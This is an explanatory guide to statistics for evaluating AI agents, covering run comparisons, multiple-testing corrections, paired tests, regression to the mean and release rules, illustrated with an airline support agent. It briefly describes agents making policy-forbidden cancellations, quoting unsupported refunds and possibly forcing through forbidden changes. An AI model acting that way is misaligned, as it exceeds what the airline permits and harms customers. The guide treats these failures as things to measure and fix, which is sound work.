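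If an agent passes a task in some runs and fails it in others, the task is within its ability. Once the team has ruled out outages and errors by the simulated customer, those failures suggest unstable behaviour. The number of such tasks varies by agent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 150 software-repair tasks eight times each. It passed 77 every time, failed 28 every time and had mixed results on 45. A smaller Qwen model passed 14 every time, failed 65 every time and had mixed results on 71.

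### Comparing passed and failed runs of the same task

When an agent passes a task on some runs and fails it on others, an engineer can compare a passed run with a failed one and look for where they diverge. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which the engineer compares the agent's actions and stated reasoning, marks where the two runs diverge, and then looks for differences that hold across several passed and failed runs.

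*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns web agents' runs wherever they reach the same state, then finds the first step that leads to failure. For most agents, that step was opening the wrong item's page in 33–79% of cases.

The best way to compare passed and failed runs depends on the kind of task. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduced each run to a sequence of step types. Successful software repairs used 16 different transitions between steps, while failed ones used 60. On τ²-bench, passed and failed runs used exactly the same transitions, but at different frequencies. A list of tool names will therefore often look normal in a failed airline run, so the engineer has to compare the arguments the agent passed to each tool and its messages to the customer.

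A single difference between passed and failed runs of one task is weak evidence of a failure pattern. Suppose a task passed three times and failed twice, and the agent didn't recheck the fare in both failed runs but did in the other three. Even if skipping the check had no effect, this match would have a one-in-ten chance of occurring, because there are ten ways to choose two runs from five. Someone who compares dozens of details will find such matches by accident. If the detail was chosen in advance, the same match in a second task with the same counts would reduce the chance to one in 100.

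### Behaviour that also occurs in successful runs

Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, searched 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified for named patterns. The agent did not run a recognised test near the end, after its last edit, in 58.2% of failed runs and 63.2% of successful runs. The pattern's high frequency in failed runs is therefore not evidence that it causes failure.

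The clearest warning sign was a "search loop", in which the agent searches or reads at least ten times in a row without editing or testing anything. It occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Banning search loops would therefore interfere with many runs that would otherwise succeed.

Some LLM judges also mark mistakes in successful runs. *Executable Prefix Values* mixed ten successful runs with failed ones and asked judges to mark the first mistake, if any, in each. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. A human annotator marked a mistake in one, and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages as the human, marked none.

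Some of those mistakes may be real, because agents often recover. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by command-line coding agents and found serious errors in successful runs too. In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, but recovery remained possible until a median of about step 12. If an error is common in both failed and successful runs, the pattern worth fixing may be the agent's failure to correct it.

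The airline team can check for this by labelling passed and failed runs together, with the outcomes hidden. It can also estimate how common a behaviour is across all 200 runs by weighting the 100 transcripts used to find the patterns. These include all 72 runs that at least one grader failed but only 28 of the 128 that both passed, so each of the 28 represents about 4.6 passed runs. Suppose the agent quoted an unsupported refund amount in 36 of the 72 and seven of the 28. That is 43% of the transcripts, but the seven represent about 32 passed runs, so the estimate for the full suite is 36 + 32 = 68 runs out of 200, or 34%.

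The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* also describes reading transcripts first and then counting a pattern, using 6,390 transcripts from nine models on cybersecurity tasks. After noticing refusals in some failed runs, the researchers ran a keyword search and found one standard refusal in 30% of one model's transcripts. They also scanned both solved and unsolved tasks for several behaviours. They acknowledge that their manual reading needed a sampling procedure that could put statistical bounds on how common each feature was.

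### Hard tasks and harmful behaviour

A behaviour can be more common in failed runs simply because agents do it more often on hard tasks. In the runs that Shu and colleagues studied, search loops occurred in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones, a larger gap than the one between successful and failed runs.

The example suite shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 20 of the original 40 tasks require one change and 20 require several, and the agent sometimes reads the policy twice.

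| Tasks | Passed after a second reading | Passed without one |
|---|---|---|
| One change | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Several changes | 36 of 80 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 55 of 100 (55%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Within each kind of task, runs with a second reading scored 5 points higher than runs without one. Across the whole suite they scored 25 points lower, because the agent rereads mostly on the harder tasks.

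Mehtiyev and Assunção found such a reversal in 9,374 real runs. Earlier work, including *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), had reported that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. When Mehtiyev and Assunção first compared each agent's failed and successful runs across all tasks, they also found that failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

They then compared runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps, against 39.6 for failed runs, and were longer on 63% of the tasks. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, which explains why failed runs had looked longer.

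This doesn't mean that longer runs help, because the comparison within tasks is between different agents, and better agents may work for longer. The same problem affects another of their findings, that agents which read more code before their first edit solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). Telling a weak agent to read more might not improve it. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so they couldn't compare runs with both the agent and the task held fixed.

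Because each task in the example suite is run five times, the team can compare how often a behaviour occurs in the task's passed and failed runs. It then averages the differences across tasks. To see what chance would produce, the team shuffles the pass and fail labels among each task's five runs and recalculates the average, several thousand times. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give an average difference at least as large as the real one. Labels are shuffled only within a task so that a harmless behaviour doesn't look harmful just because it is common on hard tasks.

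Only the 16 tasks with mixed results contribute to this test. They are enough to study unfinished changes, but the five tasks with forbidden cancellations have no passed runs to compare with the failed ones.

### Testing many categories at once

If a team tests 12 behaviours unrelated to failure at the usual 5% significance threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same point with 60 tests, which would produce three false alarms on average.

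Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 simple tasks that no agent solved with 25 simple tasks that every agent solved, on 90 features. Five features had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce 4.5 on average. At most two of the five would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, and both measure how much the tests demand. They found that the differences in test demands were no longer significant among the smallest fixes, and then read the transcripts.

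Three corrections are common:

- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 12 p-values must be below 0.0042.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it can detect slightly more.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It detects more real effects but lets more false ones through.

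*LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of audits that test models for bias across many groups of people, compared these corrections on data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same groups as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a larger share of its flags were false. Two other methods for comparing groups flagged something in every dataset that had no planted effect.

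Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for leads that someone will check, and Holm suits a published claim. For example, *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how tool interfaces affect agents, applies Holm to its seven main comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg to secondary comparisons for individual models. The researchers chose the seven main comparisons before seeing the combined results.

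Correcting for 40 comparisons requires about 2.1 times as much data to detect the same difference, according to *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). The same formula gives about 1.75 times as much for 12 comparisons. Corrected tests can also be too conservative on small suites. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Holm correction's actual false-alarm rate on pass/fail data was only 1.0% with 30 items and 1.8% with 50.

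A small team can do better by using its existing runs to choose two or three suspected behaviours, then testing only those on five new rounds. Significance tests matter when the team claims that a behaviour leads to failure. The team doesn't need one to show that forbidden cancellations happen, because anyone can check each cancellation against the policy.

### ProbeAgent: testing an explanation on new tasks

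When a task never passes, the team can test an explanation by changing the task. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built a system that does this automatically. It starts from a benchmark task that the agent fails and works in four stages:

1. **Build a test.** A language model creates a new version of the task with its own environment, checker and reference solution. The system keeps it only if the reference solution passes, doing nothing fails, and a separate reviewer finds no fault such as a shortcut or a missing rule.
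2. **Explain the failure.** If the agent fails, a model records the wrong or missing action, when it happened, the condition that seems to have triggered it, and what the agent should have done.
3. **Test the explanation.** The system builds *sibling tasks*, which keep the suspected trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. The same agent then attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether it makes the same error.
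4. **Group the failures.** The system groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group.

The verdict depends on how many sibling tasks reproduce the error. Repeated errors in the same sibling count once. The last column gives the results for the 119 of 239 explanations that reached this stage.

| Result in the sibling tasks | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least three tested, and the error recurs in two-thirds or more | Agent behaviour | 20 (16.8%) |
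| At least three tested, and it recurs in fewer than two-thirds | Weak | 26 (21.8%) |
| At least three tested, and it never recurs | Task-specific | 48 (40.3%) |
| Fewer than three tested | Unverified | 25 (21.0%) |

Among the failure explanations that could be checked against enough other runs of the same task, about half described an error that never recurred. This is a good reason not to redesign an agent based on a single transcript, even a convincing one.

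The verdicts are less reliable for occasional errors. The system normally runs the agent three times on each sibling. With three siblings, it would classify an error that occurs independently in 30% of runs as agent behaviour about 73% of the time. It would classify an error that occurs in 10% of runs as task-specific about 39% of the time, even though the agent can make it on any task.

The system groups failures by cause. It turns each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can measure how similar two explanations are. It links very similar pairs, rejects very different ones, and asks a model about close neighbours in between. The failures in a group must also be more similar to one another, on average, than any of them is to a failure outside it. Without this rule, chains of links merged 650 of 961 failures into a single group. A model then writes a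 description that must fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it.

Huang and colleagues ran the system on 22 configurations of 15 models and seven scaffolds. It collected 1,244 failures in 347 environments, sorted them into 565 groups and wrote acceptable descriptions for 536. The groups are much more specific than ordinary categories. In a comparison on 961 failures, the system divided the 264 failures in a category called "incomplete" among 163 groups. One description covers agents that hand a customer over to a person and then omit the required closing actions.

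Two annotators checked the descriptions against 30 failures that the system had not used to write them. They saw each failure with its assigned description and a similar one from another group, without knowing which was which. On average, they accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. Because there were only 30 failures, the true acceptance rate for assigned descriptions could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%.

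These checks show that the descriptions usually match what happened in a transcript. They don't show that the described error caused the failure, or that correcting it would make the agent pass. Most descriptions also lack support from sibling tasks. Of the 565 groups, 404 have no linked sibling test and only 33 have the verdict "agent behaviour". Almost 64% of the groups contain only one failure, so they don't yet describe a recurring pattern.

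Huang and colleagues don't describe any control tasks with the suspected trigger removed, so an error that recurs in every sibling task might also occur without the trigger. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built the tasks, explained the failures, judged whether errors recurred and wrote the descriptions, so one misunderstanding could affect several stages. In a manual check of 20 environments, six had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

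The counts don't measure how often each failure occurs in actual use, because the system searches for failures and builds extra tasks to reproduce them. In the main set of 16 configurations, five of the starting tasks produced about 94% of the groups.

The airline team can apply the same idea by hand and add the missing control. Suppose the agent seems to make forbidden cancellations because the customer wrongly says that the ticket is refundable. The team could write three new tasks in which customers make false claims, one each about a bag fee, a name change and a travel voucher, and then write the same tasks without the false claims. If the agent wrongly agrees to the requests in both sets, the false claims aren't the trigger, and a warning about them probably won't fix the problem.

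### Ranking the patterns

Many teams rank failure patterns by frequency. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* describes a team that counted how often each failure category occurred in its conversations. This works well for a random sample of real conversations, because common requests appear more often, but in a test suite, frequency depends on which tasks someone wrote.

Severity matters too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates it by how widely the harm could spread, whether the harm is reversible, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone could notice the problem before it did harm. Its ratings are illustrative, but the criteria are useful for an airline. For example, a wrong seat is easy to correct if the customer sees it on the confirmation, but a cancelled seat may be gone once the airline has resold it.

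*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) combines severity with the number of requests in an invented example. A bank's credit assistant has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, and its chatbot has two high-severity failures in 500,000. With weights of three for critical and two for high, the assistant has 5 points per 100,000 requests and the chatbot has 0.8. Dividing by volume shows which system is riskier per request. A team choosing what to fix first in one system needs the total harm instead, so it should multiply by volume.

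The share of the airline's customers affected by an error is the share of real requests that could trigger it times the failure rate on those requests. Suppose forbidden cancellation requests make up 2% of real traffic and permitted change requests make up 60%. Suppose also that 30 tasks in the suite require a change, and that the agent leaves the change unfinished in 18 of the 150 runs of those tasks, or 12%.

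| | Forbidden cancellations | Unfinished changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs in the suite | 25 | 18 |
| Tasks affected | 5 | 13 |
| Failure rate on relevant requests | 100% | 12% |
| Expected failures per 10,000 real requests | 200 | 720 |
| Assumed cost of each | $150 | $20 |
| Expected cost | $30,000 | $14,400 |

Unfinished changes affect more customers, but forbidden cancellations cost more under these assumptions. If forbidden requests made up less than about 1% of real traffic, unfinished changes would cost more, so the team should check that share in its support logs. The $20 figure assumes that customers soon notice the missing change and write again. If one in 20 finds out only at the airport, at a cost of $500, the average cost rises to $44 and the total to $31,680.

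This calculation works badly for rare and serious errors. If the agent charged the wrong customer in one of 195 runs, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 1 to 280 per 10,000, even if the runs were independent. That interval is too wide for a useful ranking. The team should write and run several more tasks that could trigger the error before deciding how urgent it is. In the meantime, the team can require a person to approve any charge to a card that isn't on the customer's booking.

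## Checking that a fix worked and keeping the suite useful

Suppose the airline team tackles unfinished changes first because they are simple to fix. The scaffold now blocks the agent's closing message until the tool call for every agreed change has succeeded. The team also repairs the broken task, then runs the old and new versions of the agent for five rounds each. The new version scores 5 points higher.

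### Comparing two versions task by task

Both versions attempted the same 40 tasks, so the team can use a *paired comparison*, which subtracts the old version's pass rate from the new one's on each task and analyses the 40 differences. If the differences have a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error of the mean is 25/√40, or 4.0 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +13 points, so the gain is unproven.

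An unpaired comparison of the two overall scores would be much less precise. Each score has a standard error of about 6.0 points as an estimate for similar tasks, so their difference would have one of √(6.0² + 6.0²), or 8.5 points. Pairing helps because tasks that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old)

The more the two versions' low scores fall on the same tasks, the larger the covariance and the smaller the standard error of the difference. In this example, the correlation between their task scores is about 0.78. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it takes no extra runs, and recommends reporting the correlation along with the difference and its standard error.

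More runs per task would also help, because chance variation between runs accounts for about 60% of the variance of the 40 differences, according to the variance formula for the example suite. Ten runs per task would cut the standard error from 4.0 to 3.3 points, and unlimited runs would cut it to 2.4. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many runs per problem.

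A team can still justify releasing a change without proof of a gain. Given the interval, a fall of more than about 3 points is unlikely. If the change requires few resources and the team decided beforehand that it could accept a loss of up to 5 points, the team has enough evidence to release the change, but not to announce an improvement.

### The sign-flip test

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution, which suits a small suite. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use one to detect a loss of quality. Looking for a gain takes the same steps:

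1. Average each version's runs on each task, so that every task has one score per version.
2. Subtract the old score from the new one and take the mean of the 40 differences, here 5 points.
3. Give each difference a plus or minus sign at random and recalculate the mean. Changing a sign amounts to swapping the labels "old" and "new" on that task, which shouldn't matter if the versions are equally good.
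4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the random mean is at least 5 points.
5. Add one to that count and divide by 10,001. The result is the p-value.

For the example suite, the p-value would be roughly 0.13, so an ineffective fix would produce a gain this large about one time in eight.

The averaging in step 1 is essential. Kübler and colleagues point out that a team that counts every rerun as separate evidence can make the p-value as small as it likes by rerunning the same tasks.

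With only one run per task, the test just counts the tasks whose result changed. If eight tasks went from fail to pass and four from pass to fail, the p-value is the chance of at least eight heads in 12 coin tosses, or 0.19. This is a one-sided form of *McNemar's test*. Kübler and colleagues applied it to 25,282 questions. Rerunning an unchanged model, or moving it to different hardware or serving software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the individual scores, and the test correctly flagged none of these cases. It did flag a compressed version of the model that scored only 0.8 points lower, a difference far too small for a suite of 40 tasks to detect.

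A team that tries several versions at once also needs a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired comparisons and such a correction.

### Why failed tasks improve without a fix

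Suppose the team runs one round, changes the agent and reruns only the 13 or so tasks that failed. About four of them will pass even if the change did nothing. The average of p(1 − p) in the example suite is 0.0975, so about 3.9 of the 40 tasks will fail in one round and pass in the next. About as many would pass first and then fail, but the team won't see them because it reran only the failures.

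This is *regression to the mean*. Those tasks are on the list partly because of bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat in full.

Rerunning only the tasks where an error occurred can be misleading, even with five rounds. Unfinished changes, for example, occurred in 18 of the 65 runs of the 13 affected tasks, or 28%. But 30 tasks in the suite require a change, and if the agent had a 12% chance of making this error on each of them, five rounds would show it in about 14 tasks by chance alone. The 13 tasks may therefore be no more prone to the error than the other 17. If so, their error rate could fall from 28% to about 12% on a rerun with no fix, and the team would believe it had removed more than half of the problem.

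In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures disappear without a fix. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems on web tasks and gave each repair method up to three attempts. Rerunning the task "repaired" 6.9% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its mistakes repaired 4.3%, and adding a critic agent repaired 3.7%. Without the reruns for comparison, reflection and the critic would have seemed to work occasionally.

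Success was just as unstable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once.

They then tested a more targeted repair. Their software replayed a failed run from its record up to a suspicious step, gave the agent an instruction based on the symptom, and let it continue. With one attempt per failure, this repaired 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% when the software intervened at a random step without evidence about the symptom. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from that of the instruction.

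### Testing a fix for one failure pattern

The airline team should choose its test tasks by what triggers the error rather than where the error appeared. For unfinished changes, that means all 30 tasks that require a change. Before running anything, the team should write down that it will measure the share of runs with an unfinished change, since the overall pass rate includes many failures that this fix can't affect.

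Both versions then need fresh runs, because the old runs drew attention to the error in the first place. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 12% to 4%, you need about 180 runs of each version, or six per task. If the new version makes no such error in 180 runs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 1.7%.

The fix also has to work on requests that its author hasn't seen. The team can write new tasks with the same trigger, like the sibling tasks that Huang and colleagues generate, and hide them from whoever is working on the fix. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own memory, skills or instructions after failed runs. The agents often solved some of the tasks they had failed, but they rarely improved on new ones. On one set of web tasks, an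 agent recovered 11.1% of its earlier failures, while its success rate on 27 unseen tasks fell from 55.6% to 48.1%.

Many of the agents' lessons were wrong. On τ²-bench, reviewers found that 39% to 53% of the updates they examined blamed the wrong cause, depending on the agent. Some lessons were too broad, such as one that told the agent to stop troubleshooting and escalate after three failed explanations, even when it could still make repairs. Even when Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, scores on new tasks ended at or below the starting level in four of five configurations.

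These agents diagnosed their own failures without knowing the correct results, so an engineer who has read the transcripts should do better, but can still write a rule that fits one task too closely.

Finally, the team reruns the other ten tasks to check whether the fix broke anything else. An agent that can't close a conversation until a change succeeds might force through a change that the policy forbids. The five forbidden-cancellation tasks can't reveal this because the agent already fails them every time, so the team needs refusal tasks that the old version passes. If a release combines several changes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends removing a component and rerunning the evaluation to see what it contributes.

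### Tuning an agent to its suite

Each time a team keeps a change because it raised the score, the team fits the agent slightly more closely to those 40 tasks and to the luck of those runs. As with judge prompts, the chosen version's score will tend to overstate how good it is. If the team picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions, each run for five rounds, that score will be about 3.4 points too high on average.

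Studies of automatic tuning show that much of a gain can disappear on new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly revise an agent's prompts, tools and control logic. They used 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench for tuning, ten for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after tuning. With only two runs per task, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points.

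*DarwinX* (2026) reports a more favourable result. An agent tuned on 94 tasks went from 25 to 28 successes on 41 other tasks, but each version attempted each task only once. Even if no task got worse, chance alone would make all three changed results improvements one time in eight.

The best evidence of a lasting gain comes from *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), where the tuned prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about topics not used in tuning. The gain had looked larger on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt, and the paper attributes the difference to choosing from a small sample with a noisy judge. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which gains shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks.

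A team should therefore keep some tasks out of everyday use and run them only before a release. Ten held-out tasks are too few to confirm a small gain, since the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, but they can reveal a change that works only on familiar tasks. Once the team has used failures on the held-out tasks to make improvements, it has to replace those tasks, as it does with the judge's test set.

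### Suites for progress and suites for regressions

Anthropic separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks that the agent often fails, which leaves room to show progress. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent should already handle, so its pass rate should be near 100%, and a drop is a sign that something has broken. Capability tasks can "graduate" to the regression suite once the agent has mastered them.

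Anthropic reports that the team behind Claude Code, its coding agent, at first relied on feedback from employees and users. The team then added evaluations of narrow behaviours, such as concision and file edits, and later of broader ones, such as over-engineering. Anthropic also reports that the video-editing company Descript regularly runs one suite for quality and another for regressions.

In the example suite, the 18 tasks that the agent passed in all five runs are natural candidates for the regression suite. But the team picked them for their perfect results, so regression to the mean applies here too, and their expected pass rate on new runs is about 96%. At that rate, an unchanged agent would pass all 90 runs only about one time in 40, so requiring a perfect score would block almost every release.

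### A release rule for noisy tests

A workable rule allows some failures. The table shows how often each rule would block an unchanged agent and how often it would miss a real drop in the pass rate, assuming that the old version passes 96% of runs and that runs are independent.

| Rule for 18 tasks, five runs each | Unchanged agent blocked | Fall of 5 points missed | Fall of 10 points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
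| Block at 6 or more failures | 15% | 17% | 1% |
| Block at 8 or more | 3% | 43% | 5% |
| Block at 10 or more | 0.3% | 71% | 17% |
| Block at 10 or more; at 6 to 9, run five more rounds and block at 13 or more in total | 2% | 25% | 1% |

The last rule is the best of the four for most teams. It rarely blocks a sound release, and an unchanged agent needs the extra rounds only about 15% of the time. It misses a quarter of 5-point falls, and catching more would require more runs or cause more false alarms. These error rates hold only if the team sets both thresholds in advance and doesn't keep adding rounds until the result looks acceptable.

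*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) likewise uses three verdicts for agent tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. It estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in one scenario takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. At $5 to $15 per run, checking 50 scenarios separately would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Pooling the tasks, as in the table, is far cheaper but can hide a serious fall on a single task.

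*Sequential testing* saves runs by checking the evidence after each one. Bhardwaj uses Abraham Wald's method, which divides the probability of the results so far if the agent has become worse by their probability if it hasn't. To tell a 96% pass rate from 86%, each failure multiplies this ratio by 3.5 (14/4) and each pass multiplies it by about 0.9 (86/96). With Bhardwaj's error rates, the team blocks the release when the ratio reaches 18 and approves it when the ratio falls to about 0.105. The team would therefore block a release after three failures in a row or approve it after 21 passes in a row. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the method cut the number of runs by 78%. The airline team would have to run the tasks in random order, or the first 21 runs might cover only four or five of them.

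Before relying on any rule, the team should test it on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no real difference. The airline team can do this with two batches of runs from one version. It can also plant a fault, for example by deleting the refund instructions from the prompt, and check that the rule blocks the release. Bhardwaj calls these faults mutations and makes them in prompts, tools, models and context.

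Some tools use a much simpler rule. Microsoft's documentation describes a check that passes if the average score reaches a threshold, with no allowance for noise, so an agent whose true score is exactly at the threshold would fail about half the time. The same tool marks any task with mixed results as "flaky", a label that would apply to 16 of the 40 tasks in the example suite.

A pooled rule also treats all failures alike. If a person confirms that the agent charged the wrong customer's card, that failure alone should block the release. If a task drops from five passes to one or none, someone should read its transcripts, whatever the total.

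### How a fixed suite becomes less useful

A capability suite becomes less useful for measuring improvement once an agent passes every task it can solve, because the score can still fall but has little room to rise. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks, so Qodo built a new set of agent tests. The airline team should likewise write harder tasks before scores on the old ones reach 100%.

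Tasks can also leak into the agent. For public tasks, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends measuring the gap between public and private scores and using tasks newer than the model. Private tasks can leak when an engineer copies a failed task into the agent's prompt as an example. The agent then passes that task but may not handle other customers any better.

Customers and policies change. If the airline starts allowing free cancellation within 48 hours, several gold standards become wrong. New products bring requests that no task covers. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real use, and suggests reading a sample of real transcripts every week. The sample can supply new tasks and show whether the mix of requests has shifted.

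This upkeep needs an owner. At Anthropic, it worked best to have a dedicated team run the core infrastructure while domain experts and product teams wrote most of the tasks and ran the evaluations.

### When the judge, model or harness changes

A comparison between two versions is fair only if everything else stays the same. Suppose version A satisfied the judge on 80% of runs in June. In September the team adopts a stricter judge, and version B gets 76%. To compare the two, the team regrades A's stored transcripts with the new judge. A gets 72%, so B is 4 points better, even though its score is lower than A's score in June.

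The team has to regrade every stored run from both versions with the new judge, including those that passed. It also has to measure the new judge's error rates against the human-labelled runs, since the existing rates were measured on the old judge.

Evaluators can also use stored runs to separate the effects of two changes made at once. For example, regrading Opus 4.5's original CORE-Bench runs with the repaired grader would have shown how much of its score increase came from the grading changes rather than the new scaffold.

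The team can also run new checks on old transcripts. For example, if it adds a rule that the agent must look up the fare before cancelling, a script can apply that rule to last month's runs without running the agent again. Bhardwaj reports cost savings of up to 100% from analysing recorded runs. That figure applies only to checks that need no new runs, and recordings of the old version can't show how the new one will act.

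| What changed | What restores the comparison |
|---|---|
| Gold standard, judge prompt or judge model | Regrade the stored runs of both versions |
| A task's instruction or starting data | Run both versions again on that task |
| Harness, tools, limits or simulated customer | Run the old version in the new setup |
| The model behind the agent | Run the old and new models in the same setup |

Regrading can't help with the last three rows because the agent might have acted differently. A hosted model can also change without notice, so the team should run the regression suite on a schedule even when the team has changed nothing. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team can't rerun the old version. It can still regrade the stored runs, but any difference between those and the new version's runs may come partly from changes in the harness or tools, so the team should start a new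 baseline.
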